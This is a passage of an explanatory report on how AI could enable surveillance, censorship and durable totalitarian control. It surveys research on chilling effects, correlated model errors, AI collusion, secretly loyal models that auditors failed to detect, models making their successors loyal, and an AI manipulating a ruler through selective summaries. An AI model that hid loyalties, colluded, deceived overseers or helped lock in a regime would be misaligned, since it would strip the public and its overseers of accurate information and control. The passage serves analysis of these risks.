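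Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners during 2013. They asked nearly 6,000 people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. Searches for terms that people thought might cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10 per cent after the Snowden leaks, though Penney gives 5 per cent for the same study. Google publishes only a relative index, so the drop can't be converted into a number of searches.

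In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), the statistician Thomas Lumley questioned an earlier version of the study because searches for embarrassing subjects had fallen by a similar amount. He wrote that either something else was responsible or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for pornography. The 2015 version partly resolves this doubt, since the fall in the United States was mainly in terms that might cause trouble with the government, while searches on personally sensitive subjects fell in the other countries. But the earlier version found an effect only in the United States, which suggests that the results depend on how the researchers analyse the data.

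People's own reports can also differ from what traffic figures suggest. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* described a telephone survey of Muslim Americans in which 77.2 per cent said they knew no other Muslim who had changed their online habits to avoid the intelligence agencies. Some respondents may not have wanted to discuss this with a stranger.

### An experiment in Kazakhstan

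Experiments avoid many of these problems, because researchers choose at random whom to remind of surveillance. Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023 for *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*. He reminded one group that the government might be able to see what they did online, assured another that encryption protected their answers, and gave a third neither message. The reminder made people 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions about politics. The assurance made no detectable difference, perhaps because people didn't believe it.

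The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among those who did not. Karpa thought the better informed people knew which questions were dangerous. If this also happens outside surveys, surveillance silences most the people who could tell others something new.

Karpa's drop of 3.3 points was the effect of one extra reminder on people who already lived under surveillance, in a country where hundreds of people died in the protests of January 2022. The most frightened probably never joined the survey, so the full effect of surveillance may be larger. In a field experiment on a representative sample in a democracy, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that data collection made people censor themselves there too.

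How much people hide depends on more than surveillance. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models a citizen who also considers how much dissent the government tolerates and how severely it punishes the rest. The paper cites a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong, who deleted accounts and old posts and moved away from political subjects after a new national security law, although the surveillance technology may not have changed. The model also predicts that, all else being equal, Russians will censor themselves more than Chinese people because Russia's newest equipment for monitoring the internet is more intrusive. This would be hard to test because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

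### East Germany after the Stasi

The best evidence on long-term harm comes from East Germany, where some counties had many more Stasi informers per inhabitant than others. Simply comparing these counties would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited most heavily where people already distrusted one another or the state.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, dealt with this by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. These counties had similar economies and histories but came under different Stasi offices, some of which recruited more informers than others. They combined this comparison with an instrumental variable, a statistical method that uses only the part of a difference that comes from an outside source, in this case the way the Stasi organised its administration. The method assumes that the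 districts did not also differ in some other way that still affects people today.

Where the Stasi had used more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification, and the difference persisted. They also had lower incomes, were more likely to have been unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. The 2016 version of the study also reported less social activity in these places and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s. A 2015 draft, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, found fewer patents per person as well. Patents are the closest this research came to measuring original thought, but that result deserves little weight because the summaries of later versions leave it out.

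The harm might be different if software did the spying. Stasi informers were colleagues, neighbours and sometimes friends, so people had reason to trust one another less, and many learned after 1990 who had reported on them. If a language model reads people's messages directly, they have no friend to suspect of informing. But two people who would once have talked freely on a walk may now each worry about the phone in the other's pocket.

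### When software is the watcher

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments, with about 1,200 people in total, in which people felt less autonomy when monitored by an algorithm than by a person. Some participants recalled being monitored, some imagined working in a call centre, and others had to come up with ideas while either a person or an algorithm appeared to monitor and evaluate them. Some people may still find software less intrusive than a human observer, since it doesn't gossip or hold grudges.

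In experiments, people who thought an algorithm was watching them had fewer or worse ideas and criticised the monitoring more. In most of the experiments, they also felt less free. People who remembered algorithmic monitoring or imagined it at work were more inclined to resist it. They minded it less if its stated purpose was to help them improve rather than to judge them.

The two experiments that measured ideas were small, with 157 and 117 participants, and none of the four experiments involved politics or the police. People who would complain about software at work might not dare to complain about it to a secret police force. The results still suggest that a controller who replaces human watchers with AI could save money but cause more resentment. Calling the system a tutor or a health adviser might avoid some of that resentment.

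### Accepting wrong answers

People can also give up their own judgement without being afraid of anyone. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, called this "cognitive surrender". In their study, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, people accepted the AI's correct answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. The gap was only 13 points, and someone who never checked the answers would have no gap at all.

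AI advice can also make people less aware of their own ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question, and the AI's advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on the result, people with AI answered more questions than people without it, got fewer right and felt more confident. They must have given up some correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. When paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overruled it more often.

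Political questions are usually more like the unpaid version of this experiment. A mistake about a medicine may make someone ill, but people lose nothing by being wrong about a massacre forty years ago, so they have little reason to check. A controller could therefore keep a chatbot accurate on medicine and cooking, where users would notice mistakes, and falsify only its answers about history.

Expertise gives some protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and ordinary online workers made decisions about teaching, sometimes with a suggestion from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online workers 75.5 per cent. People who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

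Other studies found much less harm, or none. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it was unsure. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy did not fall, even though they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Many of them would presumably have got these questions wrong anyway.

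The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. When one AI model confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team turned down correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. Teams seldom gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, but they did so more than 10 per cent of the time when the AI models agreed with one another. The teams were competing and had answers to defend, unlike someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. The results also suggest that a second chatbot protects people only if it can disagree with the first.

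The way an AI presents its answer also affects how accurately people check facts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for fact-checkers. Showing them the AI's evidence without its verdict improved their accuracy when the verdict would have been right, and did no measurable harm when it would have been wrong. Other forms of help did the most good when the AI was right and the most damage when it was wrong. A regime that wanted people to accept its answers would naturally show them the verdict and withhold the evidence.

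### Writing with a biased assistant

The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment had few chances to argue, but a writing assistant can contribute to every sentence. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to suggest arguments for one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

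Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 sessions of writing with AI to study how it influences writers. Writers spent much of their time reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, instead of deciding what they thought and then finding words for it. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, and they did not notice the AI's influence, even though they were often choosing among ideas they hadn't thought of themselves.

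Even an assistant that nobody has deliberately biased can change how people's opinions appear to others. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI, and showed the results to 11,091 readers. The writers seemed more opinionated, competent and positive when they used AI. They objected to many of these changes when the researchers pointed them out, but still preferred the AI's text. Writers were also less willing to accept text from models trained to avoid the changes people disliked.

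AI writing assistants could distort how people judge each other's opinions, even if the writers' own opinions stay the same. If everyone's posts pass through the same assistant, readers see the assistant's version of those opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested nine models on drafting and polishing posts about disputed subjects, and found that they pushed the opinions in particular directions. LinkedIn already offers a feature that polishes users' posts. A state that controlled such a feature could make public opinion look different without deleting anything, through posts that the writers themselves had approved.

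### The same ideas for everyone

AI can give each person more ideas while leaving the group with fewer. If ten people each list five ideas, one that they all share and four that no one else has, the group has 41 different ideas. If they all use the same chatbot, and each lists the same six ideas from it plus two that no one else has, the group has only 26, although each person's list is longer.

Researchers have found this pattern in real groups. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the chatbot had made similar suggestions to different people. Another study compared 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, even when the researchers changed the model's instructions and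 settings. But most of this research compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, so it offers little evidence about people who use AI for part of their work.

The problem could also reinforce itself. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review of this research, warned that AI companies increasingly train new models on text from older ones. Less varied training data leads to less varied answers, and users may come to see them as the normal way to write and reason.

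One large experiment had the opposite result. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT and from earlier participants, then asked each person for an idea of their own. These ideas could become examples for later participants, so the effects could build up as they do in a real culture. When people saw many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative than usual. Seeing only a few AI ideas made no difference.

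The effect may therefore depend on how varied the AI's suggestions are, and on whether people use them alongside other people's ideas or in place of them. In a free country, people can switch to another model or ask a friend. A government that allows only one chatbot, and tunes it to give one answer on sensitive subjects, deliberately removes much of that variety.

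## Could AI systems act together to control information?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot, search the web or find an old newspaper. This helps only if those sources can give a different answer. An AI coalition, meaning several AI systems whose actions serve the same end, might prevent that. The systems may serve the same end because they agreed to, because they were given the same instructions, or because they are copies or near-copies of one another.

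To hide an event from a whole population, a coalition of AI systems would need to be present at most of the points through which news travels, including search engines, content moderation, news services, translation, archives and personal assistants. The systems would have to serve the same end, and either co-ordinate or be so alike that they didn't need to. The coalition would also succeed only if people had no other way to check, such as a foreign radio station or a witness they could talk to freely.

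AI systems could keep news from the public without any of them lying. Suppose a dam bursts in a remote valley. A moderation system removes the survivors' posts as unconfirmed rumours. A news assistant leaves the story out because no major outlet has reported it, and a search engine puts the only local report on the ninth page of results. Each decision has an ordinary reason, but together they keep people elsewhere from hearing about the dam.

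### Why similar systems don't need to conspire

Suppose people can learn about an event through five channels, and each channel hides it with probability 0.3. If the channels are independent, the probability that all five hide it is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243

If five channels each hide 30 per cent of events, independently of one another, only about 0.24 per cent of events disappear completely. If all five run the same AI model, and it treats an event the same way every time, they hide the same events and 30 per cent disappear. That is more than 120 times as many, although each channel hides no more than before.

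Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used a standard formula for how often two models make the same mistake, which applies equally to two channels that hide things. If the channels hide events with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both hide the same event with probability:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

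Here ρ is the correlation between them. When both probabilities are 0.3, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21ρ, so the two channels hide the same event 9 per cent of the time if they are independent (ρ = 0) and 30 per cent of the time if they always act alike (ρ = 1).

### How alike are leading models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random picks would match 33 per cent of the time, but people would probably also match more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models may become more similar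 as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But if 20 news services chose their stories in this way, many stories might not appear in any of them.

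In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine leading models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. To measure how much the nine opinions were worth, Kohli used this formula:

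k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above 2.6. The same measure gave between four and six for human annotators. Agreement between the models was still informative, since they were right about 91 per cent of the time when all nine agreed.

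A correlation of 0.39 would make a large difference to the five channels. Suppose they all follow the same model for 39 per cent of events and decide independently about the rest, which gives each pair of channels that correlation. The share of events that all five hide is then:

0.39 × 30% + 0.61 × 0.24% ≈ 12%

This is nearly 50 times the figure for independent channels. Other patterns with the same correlation between pairs would give somewhat different results.

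Forecasts can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. Models can also be confidently wrong together. In a small test of 46 questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all got the same six wrong.

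Choosing models from different developers may help less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues used signals inside models to test whether pairs of them accepted the same false claims. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9 against 9.8 per cent). With another way of reading the signals, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so choosing accurate models with different weaknesses would help much more than choosing different developers.

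Some claims about how similar AI models' answers are have been exaggerated. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" and reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 newer models for such a metaphor 50 times each. About 80 per cent of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest contained dozens of other comparisons, and time was one of the 12 subjects they tried that produced the least varied answers. They also noted that the original study had not collected human answers for comparison. When they changed the prompt, the models' answers became more varied.

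Models differ far more in what they refuse to discuss than in the mistakes and metaphors that these studies measured. Refusal rates varied widely among the four Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested. The most open one refused only about 10 per cent of the political questions, so all four could have refused at most that share together. Similar training therefore explains shared gaps, such as events that hardly anyone wrote about, better than it explains why models would withhold the same information. To make different companies' models do that, someone would probably have to control their tuning or instructions.

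### A shared preference for AI-written text

AI systems could also favour the same sources without being told to. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by an AI model, and asked which item they would recommend. When GPT-4 wrote the AI description of a product, the models chose the AI-described item 89 per cent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific papers (78 against 61 per cent) and films (70 against 58 per cent).

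There were only 13 human judges, and the models are now old. But if search engines and news assistants have the same preference, a ministry's AI-written statement could rank above a survivor's own account of the burst dam. The survivor could ask an AI model to rewrite the account, but people without access to a good model, or the confidence to use one, would be at a disadvantage.

The models don't seem to have favoured their own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed 21,828 of their choices and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict. That difference could easily be chance, though the study would probably have detected one of 3.4 points or more. A propagandist might therefore need only one version of a text for several companies' models to favour it.

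### One owner, many systems

The simplest way to give AI systems the same goal is to own them all. A company with a search engine, a video site, a translation service and a popular assistant could instruct all four to avoid a subject. It could also run them all on copies of one model and tune only that model. A government can get a similar result by regulating companies it doesn't own, as China does.

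Such an owner still needs employees to write the instructions, test them and keep quiet about them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader could replace soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse an order, with AI systems loyal to one person. The researchers were mainly concerned about armies, but they also warned that loyal AI systems in government could make surveillance, censorship and propaganda easier.

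They didn't expect this loyalty to arise by default, since many people would want government systems to obey the law. But they described several ways a leader might get it anyway. In one, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some remaining staff ask for ethical limits as well, but managers refuse because the limits would slow the work. The system will then carry out orders that are unethical but legal. These scenarios all depend on AI that can replace the relevant staff, a capability Forethought considered far beyond the systems of 2025.

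### Hidden loyalties

An owner could also hide the systems' shared goal from the people who use them. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a secretly loyal model advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. A newspaper might use such a model to summarise the news without knowing that it always softens stories about one politician.

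In July 2025, people found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some sensitive political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the case to illustrate what undisclosed loyalty could look like, whether or not anyone planned it. The case also shows that users can sometimes detect such behaviour quickly.

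A deliberate attempt might be harder to detect. The agenda describes an experiment in which researchers gave small models narrow loyalties that affected their behaviour only in certain conditions. Auditors who could only question the models could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones. Nobody has yet shown that a model can have a broad hidden loyalty, which would require it to judge for itself when and how to help its patron.

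Davidson and his co-authors worried most about AI systems building their own successors. An executive could tell today's systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same for the one after it. The executive would have to give the order only once, and few people might be involved in later development. A loyalty that began inside one company could spread to government offices, newsrooms and schools as they adopted the company's newer models.

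If one company's model is secretly loyal to its chief executive, a rival's model probably isn't, so comparing their results could reveal the loyalty, though not a mistake that both models make. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* therefore recommends giving models from several companies the same task. This would fail if one person or state had compromised all the companies, or if one company were so far ahead that no other company's model could check its model's work. The essay describes such a lead as more likely than not.

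Comparing models' answers also reveals some kinds of bias better than others. The difference is obvious if one model praises a minister and two others list his convictions. But if the biased model omits an obscure scandal that the other two have no information about, all three answers look the same.

### Collusion without an order

AI systems might also act together to pursue goals that no person gave them. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes a possible scenario, not a prediction, in which AI systems in different important jobs work together to take control from people.

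Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divided the ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** systems with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** systems with different goals fail to co-operate.
- **Collusion:** systems co-operate when people do not want them to, for example by keeping prices high when they are supposed to compete.

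People usually collude in secret and on purpose. Hammond and colleagues pointed out that simple software may have no intentions, and that systems can act alike without exchanging messages because of a common cause, such as the same training. A court might therefore struggle to prove that copies of one model conspired.

The best real-world evidence of collusion between AI systems comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using software to set prices in 2017. The software took account of competitors' prices, past prices and the weather. Stations' margins over wholesale prices rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues thought these increases strongly suggested that the software had learned to collude.

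Software can learn this without any agreement. Suppose two stations both charge a high price, and then one station's program lowers its price. That station attracts more drivers until the other program matches the cut, and then both stations earn less. If this happens often enough, each program may learn not to cut prices. Economists have seen simple learning programs settle on high prices in simulated markets without being told to co-operate.

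Language models have done something similar. In a 2024 experiment, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer used agents built on GPT-4 to set prices for competing firms. The agents were instructed to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and they kept prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices went. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents for collusion, cites another experiment in which language-model agents competing to sell several products divided the market between them.

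Programs can interact in strange ways without colluding. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million, a price that could not have benefited either seller.

These results are also hard to apply to information. High prices benefit both petrol stations, and each can easily see what the other charges. Rival news assistants may not benefit from hiding the same event, and one that reports it could gain users. They would all benefit from hiding it if a regulator fined any company whose assistant mentioned it, but then the shared goal would come from the regulator.

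Very similar systems might co-operate for a different reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both co-operate than if both betray each other, but each does better still by betraying a player who co-operates. Some philosophers argue that a player who faces a near-copy should co-operate, because the copy will probably make the same decision. Two copies of a model could in theory reason this way without communicating, but this doesn't show that any have colluded against the public.

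AI systems can also cause harm together without coordinating, as Facebook's recommendation software did in Myanmar. Facebook wanted people to spend more time on its site, and its software learned to promote outrage because it kept them watching. Nobody had told the software to promote hatred, but it strongly influenced what people saw. In an interview with Spotmedia, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari cited the company's internal research, which estimated that 53 per cent of the videos watched in Myanmar had been played automatically. He said the hatred spread this way contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017.

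### The captured dictator

If one person held all the power, a coalition of AI systems could deceive that person instead of everyone. Harari told Spotmedia that subordinates had usually been a greater threat to autocrats than revolutions, and that an autocrat who gave AI too much power might become its puppet. A system that learned to manipulate the US president could still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

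Suppose a ruler reads a summary each morning, written by an AI system from police files, economic figures and private messages. The system could influence his decisions without lying, by including every rumour about one general and leaving out every rumour about another. The ruler would find this hard to detect because he can't read the files himself, which is why he uses the system.

Human advisers can do the same thing, but a dictator can play them off against one another because they compete for his favour and may be glad to expose a rival's lie. He could try this with AI by asking five ministries for separate reports, but if they all use the same model, he is like the citizen whose five channels all hide the same events.

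Harari's argument depends on the ruler trusting the system. In a talk transcribed on archive.tw, he said that the only thing missing was enough trust in the algorithm among leaders, and that this kind of takeover was far more likely than a robot rebellion. A paranoid ruler may be slow to trust an algorithm, but he may distrust his officials even more. No AI system is known to have gained control of a ruler in this way.

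AI systems would have to deceive more people in a democracy than in a dictatorship, but a democracy's protection also depends on those people having different sources. If members of Congress, judges and journalists all rely on the same few models to summarise documents, the same omission could mislead them all. Unlike the dictator's officials, though, they could safely report the omission if they noticed it.

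### What could break a coalition

Rival developers have a reason to expose one another. If four assistants omit a massacre from their answers, the owner of a fifth can publish the comparison and win their users. Developers in different countries also answer to different governments, which seldom want to hide the same facts. But a rival's honest answer doesn't help people whose government blocks it. There may also be fewer rivals in future. Forethought expected rising costs to force some developers out, and thought that a company whose AI could do its research might gain a large lead.

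Systems with separate aims would also have to agree on what to hide. Petrol stations only have to settle on a price, but a false account of a war contains thousands of names, dates and places. Two systems inventing accounts separately would soon contradict each other. Silence is much easier to co-ordinate, because two systems that both leave out a battle can't disagree about how many people died in it. Without a common instruction, AI systems are therefore more likely to hide the same event than to invent the same false one. They could still repeat the same lie if one system published it and the others learned from the published text.

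Leaks are another problem for a coalition. A company's employees may talk to journalists, and users can save and compare answers. An owner who replaces employees with AI has fewer people who might leak, but can't stop millions of users from noticing an odd answer. Omissions are harder to detect, because users notice them only if they already know what is missing.

Nobody has shown that separate AI systems can form a lasting coalition to control information. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most work on AI collusion was either speculative or limited to simple settings, and their examples from real markets involved ordinary commercial software. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will soon conspire on their own initiative, but systems that share an owner or a regulator could restrict the same information without conspiring. Chinese chatbots, for example, already avoid many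 of the same subjects because their developers follow the same rules.

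## Would such control last?

Chinese chatbots will avoid the same subjects only as long as the Communist Party can punish the companies that make them. How long control of information lasts therefore depends on how long the controller stays in power. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last very long. Hitler ruled for 12 years, and the Communists ruled Russia for 74, killing far fewer people after Stalin died. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than either. No government has come close to stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian order that lasts for centuries or longer because nothing inside or outside it can end it.

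Getting rid of a dictator often leaves the dictatorship in place. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They defined a regime by the written and unwritten rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. About 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. When Iranians drove out the Shah in 1979, for example, clerics set up a new dictatorship. A new dictatorship could inherit the old one's cameras, files and AI models, so people might live under such control for centuries even if no single regime lasted that long.

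### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Foreign armies removed the Nazis, Mussolini, Japan's wartime government and the Khmer Rouge. AI would prevent such defeats if it made one state too strong for anyone to fight, which 80,000 Hours considers possible. Nuclear weapons may already protect some regimes from invasion, including North Korea's. But if several powerful states had similar AI, a totalitarian one could still lose a war.

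Other regimes changed after their founder died. Mao's successors let people in China live fairly normal lives again, and moved towards a market economy. But a dictator's death seldom brings down the regime itself. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases the regime survived the following year, according to a university summary, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). When leaders left in other ways, such as coups or wars, the figure was 43 per cent. A dictator who dies in office usually still has loyal followers, who want to keep their privileges and so have a reason to agree on a successor.

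One year is a short time, however, and a regime can survive while giving up its totalitarian aims, as China's did. Even if a regime is likely to survive each succession, its chance of surviving all of them shrinks over the centuries. Suppose it changes leaders every 20 years and has an 87 per cent chance of surviving each change. Its chance of lasting 200 years is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25 per cent, and its chance of lasting a thousand is 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, even if nothing else threatens it. With a 99 per cent chance each time, it would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. A technology that made each succession slightly safer could therefore greatly increase a regime's chance of lasting for centuries.

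A ruler's own colleagues are a more common danger than foreign armies. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) uses data on more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds between 1789 and 2016. The most common endings were coups and changes guided by the people in power. AI should help a ruler watch his generals and ministers, since there are few of them and he already knows who they are, and this could make coups rarer. But AI could also make coups easier to carry out. A coup usually takes many conspirators because the plotters need thousands of soldiers to obey them. If software ran the army, one administrator with the right passwords might be enough.

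In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz reported that popular revolts had removed a growing share of autocrats since the Cold War, and coups a shrinking share. Caplan is more sceptical about revolts, and in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007) he criticised the economist Ludwig von Mises for believing that dictators must follow public opinion or lose power. AI could hinder a revolt by keeping people from finding out how many others agree with them, and by replacing soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

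Rulers can also stop believing in the system, which is how Caplan explains the fall of the Soviet Union. He wrote on the economics website Econlib (2010) that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". In his view, Stalin would have saved the regime by murdering a few million people, starting with active dissidents and eventually including anyone who had visited the West. AI surveillance might expose doubters before they rose to the top, though ambitious officials are practised at hiding their doubts. But it could not make a reluctant leader order a massacre, so to prevent this kind of ending a regime would have to take the decision away from people altogether.

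### The case for permanence

Writing for Econlib (2005), Caplan summarised a dilemma for totalitarian regimes, whose officials can lose faith when they see how people live abroad. To last, a regime needs successors who believe in it, but if it keeps future leaders ignorant of the outside world, the country falls dangerously behind its rivals. He concluded that the main technological danger was anything that helped to solve the succession problem, and that the main political danger was movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind and no foreign army to fear.

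Caplan was thinking of technologies such as genetic screening. Leaving an AI system in charge, as 80,000 Hours imagined, would solve the problem of succession more directly, because no human would need to take over.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the fullest argument of this kind in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Lock-in means that some feature of a society becomes fixed for a very long time. They assumed AI systems that could do any work people can do, and that developers could reliably give such systems chosen aims. A regime could then fix its aims as follows:

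1. It stores the aims digitally, in many copies, and regularly repairs any copy that has changed.
2. It also stores the AI system that interprets the aims. Human judges gradually change how they read a constitution, but a fresh copy of the original system could rule on every new case.
3. AI systems do the work of officials, police and soldiers, and check one another for changes in behaviour.
4. The regime becomes so dominant that no outside power can disturb it.

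Storage is the easiest part, because a computer can correct errors by comparing copies. Suppose it keeps three copies of every bit, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing before the next check. The computer restores the original by majority vote, which fails only if at least two copies have changed. The chance of that is about three in a trillion, and more copies would make it smaller. Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that institutions of this kind could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

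Their conclusion is about what would be possible, and offers little evidence on whether anyone will do it. The difficult part is making the AI system pursue the intended aims in the first place, since perfect copies would preserve any mistake in those aims. Developers can't yet give an AI system exact aims, or be sure that they have. The regime would also have to decide whether to replace its AI with better versions, and each replacement would itself be a succession. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could soon fix the course of the long-term future, listed lock-in among the weak points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

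Automated enforcers might never change sides the way soldiers in Petrograd did in 1917. But if they are all copies of one model, they will tend to fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 human guards has a 1 per cent chance of refusing an order to shoot. If they decide independently, about ten will refuse and about 990 can carry on. If 1,000 AI guards have the same chance of refusing but always react alike, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all refuse. Over 100 such crises, the chance of at least one complete failure is about 63 per cent. The regime could reduce this risk by using several different models, but the models might then disagree.

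### How likely is it?

In his 2008 chapter, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He admitted that this involved guesswork and also estimated how the figure would change under different conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
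| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Nearly all the danger in Caplan's estimate therefore comes from countries merging or conquering one another. If the last two conditions were the only possibilities, his overall figure would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a single world government. None of his conditions concerns AI. If AI let a regime last in a world of many countries, his figure of 0.1 per cent would be much too low. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

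80,000 Hours estimated the chance of permanent totalitarian rule over the next century at about 0.3 per cent by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology would make such rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone would then try to establish it, and a 5 per cent chance that they would succeed. If the technology is certain to arrive, the estimate rises to 1.25 per cent. If an attempt is also certain, the estimate is 5 per cent and depends entirely on the guess about success, which has the least evidence behind it.

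Caplan's 5 per cent would be about 0.5 per cent a century if the risk were constant, close to the estimate by 80,000 Hours. But the figures describe different events over different periods, and neither is based on past cases, because there are none. Djuve and colleagues began their study with the words "All political regimes eventually die", but none of the regimes that have ended could hand power to an AI system that doesn't age.

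### What could still bring it down

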